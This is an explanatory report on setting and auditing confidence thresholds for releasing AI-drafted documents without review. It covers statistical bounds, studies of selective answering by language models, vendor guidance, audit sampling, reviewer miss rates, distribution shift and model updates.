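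bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

This bound is valid but much looser. With no errors, it takes 600 accepted documents for the bound to fall below 5 percent, compared with 59 for the exact bound. For nine errors in 300, it gives 10.1 percent. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore use the exact bound, which they describe as the tightest possible in this setting.

### Testing several thresholds on one sample

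The exact bound has a 5 percent risk of being too low for a single threshold chosen in advance. The risk increases if someone tries many thresholds and keeps the best. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above 5 percent. Each has nearly a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the 20 tests were independent, at least one would pass about 64 percent of the time. Thresholds tested on the same sample share many of their accepted documents, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5 percent.

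The simplest remedy is a separate test set. An engineer can use any method to choose a threshold on one graded sample, then check only that threshold on a new graded sample. If it fails, trying other thresholds on the same test set again raises the risk that one passes by chance.

If the engineer lists K thresholds in advance, they can use a single sample by testing each threshold at δ/K instead of δ. This correction keeps the total risk at or below δ. For 20 thresholds, each test must then reach 99.75 percent confidence, which raises the number of error-free documents needed from 59 to 117. In the 600-draft example, the corrected bound for the 0.97 threshold would be 4.6 percent, so the threshold would still pass.

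Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm starts in the middle of the sorted scores, moves to a lower threshold if the bound meets the target and to a higher one if it doesn't, and halves the remaining range each time. A sample of 5,000 images needs 13 tests, so each test uses δ/13. They set δ to 0.001 and tried six error targets from 1 to 6 percent on CIFAR-10. In every case, the error rate on separate test images was below the calculated bound.

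Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing δ. Before looking at the grades, the engineer decides to test the thresholds from strictest to lowest, each at the full δ. The engineer stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. This can produce a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ. Learn then Test, a general statistical framework by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, treats each threshold as a hypothesis and allows either this procedure or a correction.

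In the 600-draft example, the thresholds 0.99 and 0.97 pass and 0.95 fails, so the procedure selects 0.97. Starting with too strict a threshold can make the procedure stop too early. If the strictest threshold accepted only 30 documents, the bound on its error rate would be 9.5 percent even with no errors, and the procedure would stop there, although a slightly lower threshold might have passed.

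### A confidence-interval method for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies such bounds to language models. Its method, called CIC, gives every answer in a calibration set a confidence score and a grade. It then calculates an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers at each candidate threshold. Of the thresholds whose bound meets the target, it chooses the one that accepts the most answers. If none does, it reports that the target is unattainable. The scores don't have to be calibrated.

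The experiment covered seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia questions and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The score was semantic entropy, calculated from ten sampled answers to each question. Each of 100 trials split the questions at random into equal calibration and test halves. The table shows the trivia results for a 5 percent target and the exact bound.

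| Model | Wrong without a threshold | Splits in which CIC found a threshold | Average coverage | Average accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 100 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.8% | 100 | 67.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 100 | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 100 | 56.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 96 | 39.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 66 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
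| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 1 | 29.9% | 5.7% |

With answers ranked by semantic entropy, four of the seven models could answer more than half of the questions with an error rate of about 4 percent. Vicuna 13B and Llama 3.1 8B made almost the same number of errors overall, but Llama's coverage, the share of questions it answered, was 15 percentage points higher, presumably because its scores separated right from wrong answers better. With the Hoeffding bound, six of the seven models never reached the 5 percent target, so the choice of formula alone can determine whether a company finds a usable threshold.

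The study handles multiple thresholds in two ways. Its theorem uses the correction, with K thresholds fixed in advance and each tested at δ/K. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou use the full δ and describe this as testing in a fixed order, because the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold. But their printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set and keeps the most lenient threshold that passes, even if stricter ones failed, whereas fixed-order testing would stop at the first failure. The theorem doesn't cover the printed algorithm, and they acknowledge that the exact guarantee is clearest for a list of thresholds chosen in advance. A company that wants the guarantee should use such a list with the correction.

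The average error rate was above the 5 percent target in two cases. For Vicuna 7B in the table, the average comes from a single split. For Vicuna 13B on the multiple-choice questions, CIC found a threshold in only 14 of 100 splits, and the accepted answers had an average error rate of 5.5 percent.

Such results can occur even with a valid procedure, because finding no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee. Suppose 100 teams each have a system that can't get its error rate down to 5 percent at any threshold. At 95 percent confidence, about five of them could still find a threshold that passes by luck, and all five thresholds would have true error rates above 5 percent. Passing once is therefore weaker evidence if the same system fails on most other samples, and a team that failed with one sample should not ignore that result when a second sample passes.

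The grading also limits how well the trivia results apply to technical documents. Software counted an answer as right if its sentence similarity score against the reference answer was at least 0.6. This rule can accept a sentence with a wrong torque value, and the statistical bound applies only to errors that the grading detects.

### Errors among all outputs and among released outputs

A guarantee can also limit the share of all outputs that are both released and wrong. Conformal abstention works this way. It has the same weakness as conformal factuality, which counts an empty answer as correct. Terven and colleagues point out that this share is different from the error rate among released answers. The two are related by

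accepted error rate = share of all outputs released and wrong / coverage

In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 drafts were released, and 48 of those had errors. The released errors make up 4.8 percent of all drafts, while the accepted error rate, measured among released drafts only, is 8 percent.

The gap is much wider in real experiments by Terven and colleagues, who used the corrected P(True) scores and the trained selector to decide which trivia answers to release. The third column is calculated from the other two.

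| Method | Coverage | Released and wrong, share of all questions | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected P(True) | 20.2% | 4.6% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 4.5% | 14.5% |

Both methods would meet a 5 percent limit on the share of all questions, and by that measure they are almost identical. Among released answers, the selector made far fewer errors. (Neither method was designed to give a conformal guarantee, and the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.85, so a 5 percent accepted error rate wasn't the aim.)

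A limit on the share of all outputs that are both accepted and wrong is still useful for estimating the total damage from a fixed number of drafts. Dividing that limit by the coverage, the share of outputs accepted, gives the limit on the error rate among accepted outputs. At 20 percent coverage, keeping that error rate to at most 5 percent requires a limit of 1 percent on all outputs.

### Vendors' accounts of complaints and invoices

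The software companies Snowflake and Microsoft have published advice on thresholds based on their own products. Both accounts are about classification or extracting values from existing documents, where each item usually has one right answer. Neither includes a test of writing technical documents.

Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess* describes an experiment in which a model sorted financial complaints into seven categories, such as mortgages and credit cards. The complaints came from an archive of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and an answer counted as wrong if it differed from the bureau's recorded category. Nobody checked those categories independently, so some of the errors may be mistakes in the records.

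The experiment used three separate samples of complaints, with duplicates and near-duplicates removed. In the first 300 complaints, 138 of the 141 answers in the top score range were right, so high scores were informative. Snowflake used the next 300 to choose the threshold. It tried every distinct score and, among those that accepted at least 100 complaints with an observed error rate of at most 5 percent, chose the one with the highest coverage. This threshold, about 0.906, accepted 131 complaints, six of which were wrongly classified.

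That sample alone could not show that the error rate was below 5 percent. The observed rate was 4.6 percent (six errors in 131), but the exact upper confidence bound is about 8.8 percent, even without correcting for trying many thresholds. Snowflake therefore tested the same threshold on 3,000 new complaints, with a threshold of 0.8 for comparison.

| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Errors | Accepted error rate | 95% upper bound |
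|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,340 | 78.0% | 158 | 6.75% | 7.67% |
| About 0.906 | 1,524 | 50.8% | 55 | 3.61% | 4.50% |

The chosen threshold met the 5 percent target with confidence, but it sent almost half of the complaints to a reviewer. The test complaints may have been easier than those used to choose the threshold, since the model was right on 87.9 percent of them overall, compared with 82.7 percent in the earlier sample. The test complaints were also more recent, and about 61 percent concerned credit reporting, compared with about 33 percent in the earlier sample.

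Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would have released 816 more complaints, of which 103, or 12.6 percent, were wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs of reviews and errors. If a review costs $5 and a misrouted complaint costs $100, the total cost is $19,100 at the 0.8 threshold, $12,880 at the stricter threshold, and $15,000 if every complaint is reviewed. If a misrouted complaint costs only $20, the 0.8 threshold is cheaper, at $6,460 compared with $8,480 for the stricter one.

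Azure Content Understanding, a Microsoft service, extracts values such as invoice totals from documents and gives each one a confidence score. Microsoft's guidance recommends different thresholds for different fields, for example a low one for comments and a high one for a contract's end date. This fits the cost rule, because a wrong date can do more damage than a wrong comment. In another example, a document goes to manual review if the score for the invoice total is below 0.80. By the cost rule, that threshold is right only if a wrong total costs five times as much as a review, and a wrong total on a large invoice may cost far more than that.

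In its documentation for training custom extraction models, Microsoft also advises developers to aim for an estimated accuracy of at least 80 percent, and close to 100 percent for financial or medical records. Estimated accuracy describes a model's performance on similar documents, so it can't serve as a threshold for a single field's confidence score.

The scores in Content Understanding come from a separate model trained to estimate whether an extracted value is reliable. Microsoft (2026) reports that an update improved this model's AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank correct values above wrong ones, by up to 14 percent in internal tests. Better ranking can raise coverage at the same error rate, but a company still has to test on its own documents to find the right threshold.

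Filcik (2026) makes the same point in *From extraction to action*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog. He reports that a large insurer cut its review work by nearly 50 percent with these scores, and he attributes this to calibrating them on representative documents instead of relying on a single "magic" threshold. A company can always reduce reviews by lowering the threshold, so a smaller workload isn't evidence of accuracy by itself. To judge the result, we would also need the error rate among the values nobody reviewed.

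Field-level thresholds could also work for technical manuals that contain values software can extract, such as torques and pressures. A company could send an engineer only the critical values with low scores. It would still need a separate review for the explanations, the order of the steps and any omissions, since none of these has a field to score.

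## How should a threshold be checked once it is in use?

To check a threshold in use, a company has to grade a random sample of the drafts the system accepts. Reviewing only the rejected drafts doesn't show the error rate among the accepted ones. Suppose a system accepts 600 of 1,000 drafts, and reviewers find 100 errors in the other 400. They would find the same 100 whether the accepted drafts contained 6 errors or 60. Complaints from technicians don't show the error rate either, because people report only the errors they notice.

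### Auditing accepted documents

An audit could work as follows:

1. Define what counts as an error, including omissions, and separate serious errors from minor ones.
2. Divide the accepted documents by type and risk, and draw a random sample from each group. Doing this before release allows reviewers to correct the errors they find.
3. Hide the scores, and mix in some rejected drafts so that reviewers can't tell which documents the system accepted.
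4. Calculate the observed error rate and its exact upper bound for each group.
5. Compare the results with limits set before the grading began.

If the groups are sampled at different rates, the overall error rate is a weighted average:

overall error rate = Σ_g w_g × e_g

Here w_g is group g's share of all accepted documents and e_g is the error rate in its sample. Suppose 80 percent of accepted documents are routine and 20 percent are safety-critical. An engineer grades 150 of each and finds three errors in the routine documents (2 percent) and nine in the critical ones (6 percent). The overall estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 percent. Pooling the samples would give 12/300, or 4 percent, because critical documents make up half of the sample but a fifth of accepted documents. The upper bounds are 5.1 percent for routine documents and 10.2 percent for critical ones, so neither group has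 been shown to meet a 5 percent limit.

The limits in step 5 can differ by risk. Here is an example for a sample of 300 documents from one group and a 5 percent limit:

| Errors found | Conclusion at 95% confidence | Routine documents | Safety-critical documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Error rate is below 5% | Continue | Continue |
| 9–21 | Inconclusive | Continue, with a larger sample next time | Suspend automatic acceptance |
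| 22 or more | Error rate is above 5% | Suspend automatic acceptance | Suspend automatic acceptance |

Both rules have drawbacks. The rule for critical documents would often suspend a system whose true error rate is only 3 percent. The rule for routine documents would fail about 30 percent of the time to suspend a system whose true error rate is 8 percent.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers don't find every error, so the observed error rate is usually too low. If they find a share d of errors and never flag a correct document, then

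true error rate = observed error rate / d

If reviewers find 70 percent of errors, an observed rate of 2 percent implies a true rate of about 2.9 percent. The upper bound needs the same correction. Showing that the true rate is below 5 percent requires a bound below 3.5 percent on the observed rate, which takes 85 accepted documents with no detected errors instead of 59.

A company can estimate d by planting known errors. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, d is about 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 55 to 82 percent. If the observed error rate is 2 percent, the true rate could then be between 2.4 and 3.6 percent, not counting sampling error in the 2 percent itself. Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones.

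Another option is to have two people review the same documents separately. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first reviewer's errors, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be about 15. Together they found 14, so about one was probably missed. This assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, the true total is higher.

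Reviewers can also mark correct documents as wrong, which makes the observed error rate too high. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested the effect of wrong grades on thresholds chosen for a 10 percent error limit on school science questions. With correct grades, the threshold for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, accepted 85 percent of answers. With noise in 5 percent of the grades, it accepted 57 percent, and with noise in 10 percent, only 8.5 percent. The error limit still held, but the higher noise level removed most of the saving in review time.

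Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, is a reason to hide scores from reviewers. Someone who sees a score of 98 may check the document less carefully, which would lower d. The wording of a draft can have a similar effect. AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*, a report on a 2026 conference talk for medical writers, points out that human writers hedge when they are unsure, and reviewers have learned to look for that hedging. Language models don't hedge in the same way, so reviewers lose a cue about where to check.

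Terven and colleagues had a reviewer check the software that graded their trivia answers. The reviewer couldn't see the software's grades or which method had produced each answer, but did see grades proposed by ChatGPT, so automation bias could have affected this check too. Of 62 answers the software had marked wrong, the reviewer judged 40 correct. The software had rejected these mostly because it required an exact match with a reference answer. As in Sánchez's audit, strict matching overstated the number of errors, though this sample wasn't designed to measure by how much.

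### When documents, prompts or models change

A threshold can fail under distribution shift, when the documents it is applied to differ from those used to choose it. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed this in an early language model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. At a score of 0.6, about 80 percent of its answers were right on questions like those in its training data, but only 45 percent were right on questions from other collections.

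Researchers reduced the problem by training a separate program to predict errors, using graded answers to familiar questions and to one collection of unfamiliar ones. They tested it on familiar questions mixed with a different unfamiliar collection. With accuracy held at 80 percent, the share of questions answered rose from 48 to 56 percent. Including some unusual documents in a calibration set may therefore help even if future documents are unusual in a different way.

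Recent results show how large the effect can be for current open models. Terven and colleagues trained a selector on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions, a set of Google search questions. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold for Qwen3-4B with one prompt template, then used the same threshold with a different template.

| Change | Accepted error rate before | After | Coverage before | After |
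|---|---|---|---|---|
| New question set, threshold 0.65 | 16.2% | 45.7% | 41% | 14.7% |
| New question set, threshold 0.85 | 11.3% | 33.8% | 20.9% | 4.3% |
| "Reasoning" prompt template | 7.3% | 20.3% | 86.9% | 67.4% |
| "Formal" prompt template | 7.3% | 7.8% | 86.9% | 90.0% |

If the selector's scores had stayed calibrated, at most 15 percent of the answers accepted at 0.85 would have been wrong. The 33.8 percent error rate comes from only about 65 answers, and the strict grading inflates all four of the selector's error rates, but the increase is too large to ignore.

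Salem and colleagues brought the error rate with the "reasoning" template back to 6.7 percent by choosing a new threshold from graded answers. But coverage fell to 36 percent, so the new template had also made the scores less useful. The "formal" template hardly changed anything.

Other evidence on prompt wording is mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that verbalized confidence changes with the prompt, but in *I-CALM* (2026) the calibration of GPT-4o mini varied only slightly across four paraphrases of a prompt. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. A threshold can fail even when the correlation is high. If a new wording lowered every score by two points, the correlation would be perfect, but answers that used to score 95 would score 93 and no longer pass a threshold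 of 95.

A change in the mix of documents can by itself push the error rate above the limit a threshold was chosen to meet. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold to keep the error rate within 10 percent, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions. When they raised the share of hard questions from a third to a half, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent when the test questions had the same mix as the calibration questions. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, the error rate exceeded the limit in none of the trials.

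Distribution shift can also make a threshold too strict. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and applied it to the science questions. It accepted 29 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, while a threshold based on 500 graded science answers accepted 70 percent. For two other models, the MMLU-Pro threshold accepted no science answers. An audit of accepted documents wouldn't reveal this problem, but reviewers would notice that most of the drafts they receive are correct.

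### Updates to the model

A company that uses a commercial model may have little control over its updates. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied six updates of open models and found that an update can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse. The new model's confidence was the best signal of these worse answers on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, but not on harder mathematics or code. A better benchmark result therefore doesn't justify keeping the old threshold.

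The model that produces the score can change too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models rate the same machine-learning research proposals. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93 percent of the proposals received the same score as one another. No threshold can separate proposals that share a score. The new version still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone who read only the comments could easily have missed the problem. The same update didn't have this effect on scores for code reviews.

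Average scores alone don't show whether an update is harmless. The new Qwen version rated the proposals somewhat more leniently on average, but 37 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent also changed. Zhang and Yang recommend rating a fixed set of examples with both versions before switching, which takes about 200 calls. They suggest a different response to each kind of change:

- If all scores have moved by a similar amount, adjust them.
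- If the ranking has changed by more than the usual variation between repeated runs, score the documents again with the new version.
- If most scores have collapsed onto one value, don't use the new version for this task.

These scores measure the quality of proposals rather than the probability that a document is correct, and three updates are too few to show how often such failures happen. But the comparison takes little work, because a company can use drafts it has already graded. It can then choose a new threshold without grading more drafts, as long as the model and prompt that write the drafts haven't changed.

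| Change | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| New drafting model or drafting prompt | New drafts, graded to choose a threshold |
| New scoring model, scoring prompt or scale | New scores for drafts already graded |
| New product line, document type or language | Graded drafts of the new kind |
| Revised source documents | New grades for drafts based on those sources |
| New rules for searching sources or redrafting | Graded documents from the whole new process |

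Until the new threshold has passed a test on separate graded documents, reviewers should check every affected draft.

### Warning signs that need no grading

Grading takes time, so a company may also want faster warnings. Before anyone checks which documents are correct, software can track coverage, the distribution of scores, the similarity of new requests to earlier ones, and the mix of outputs. In three of the four comparisons in the earlier table, the rise in errors came with a large fall in coverage.

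Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested such signals on two small Qwen models that choose from a list of options. They simulated streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 changed ones. The table shows the share of streams in which each signal triggered an alarm after the change, with ranges for the two models. The last column gives false alarms in streams without a change.

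| Signal | New subject | Requests that often fit no option | New mix of right answers | Altered answer options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 97–98% | 94–98% | 0% | 8–34% | 2–5% |
| Distance from familiar questions | 97–98% | 98% | 0% | 0–1% | 5–6% |
| Mix of the model's answers | 94–97% | 94–98% | 95–99% | 64–70% | 6–10% |

No signal was enough by itself. When only the mix of right answers changed, the questions looked familiar and the model's confidence stayed the same, so the first two signals did not detect the change. The third signal compares the mix in the latest 50 answers with the usual mix. In the same way, a company could track what share of its accepted documents covers each product.

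An alarm also doesn't measure how much harm a change has done. In the streams with a new mix of right answers, the third signal detected a change that did little harm, since the average accepted error rate stayed below the 10 percent limit. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the larger model's accepted error rate rose to 16 percent, and switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm reduced it only to 12.5 percent, still above the limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, notes that a change in the inputs doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, and that stable inputs don't guarantee it is still correct.

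The signals can also stay flat while errors rise. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports on a classifier trained on January data from the messaging service Telegram. Its average uncertainty, calculated as 1 minus the highest probability, rose from 0.212 in January to 0.247 in March, while its error rate rose from 13.4 to 27.5 percent. By May, uncertainty had fallen to 0.242, but the error rate had risen to 34.6 percent.

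The most difficult case is concept drift, in which the right answer changes but the question doesn't. Suppose a manufacturer raises a torque specification from 25 to 30 N·m. A model that has learned the old value may keep writing 25 N·m with the same confidence, so coverage, scores and requests all look normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that methods based on confidence fail here. A company can reduce the risk by tracking revisions to its source documents and checking every accepted document that depends on a revised one.

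A second model can make grading cheaper without replacing it. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human grades with many grades from a model. The simplest estimate of this kind is

error rate ≈ model's rate on all documents + (human rate − model's rate on the sample)

Suppose a checking model flags 4 percent of 5,000 accepted documents. In a random sample of 200, it flags 5 percent, while engineers find errors in 3 percent. The estimated error rate is 4 + (3 − 5) = 2 percent. The engineers' grades correct for the model's tendency to flag too much, but the correction works only if the sample is random and the engineers grade carefully. In the study's test on question answering, more accurate checking models gave tighter bounds on the error rate.

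### Practice in litigation and regulatory writing

Lawyers have a similar problem when they use software to find evidence among millions of documents, because nobody reads most of the documents that the software marks as irrelevant. One established check is the elusion test, in which lawyers read a random sample of these documents and count how many are relevant. An audit of accepted drafts also samples documents that people would otherwise never review.

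A low elusion rate can be misleading if the discarded pile is large. Suppose the software finds 10,000 relevant documents and discards a million others, of which 1 percent are relevant. It has missed 10,000 documents, half of all the relevant ones. Likewise, a company that releases 50,000 documents with a 2 percent error rate releases 1,000 faulty ones.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, advises legal teams to define a complete review before they start, document how they will check it, and test early. Three of its five authors work at Relativity, which sells document-review software. The paper also describes two US court orders about checking reviews, though neither concerned confidence scores. In litigation against Uber in 2024, a court required disclosure of recall, the share of relevant documents found, but declined to set a minimum percentage.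 In a case about social media addiction, a court ordered each party to take reasonable steps to validate its review but didn't specify those steps.

Medical writers check AI-drafted regulatory documents, such as clinical trial reports. AMWA Northern California recommends matching the amount of review to the risk. For example, the ethics section of a trial report is mostly standard text and needs less review than a summary of a drug's clinical effects, which requires careful judgment. The organization also recommends using checklists for typical AI errors, such as misread data, and assigning drafting and verification to different people. This advice comes from practitioners and includes no measured error rates or proposed confidence threshold. The organization also notes that even people on the same team disagree about how much confidence is enough.
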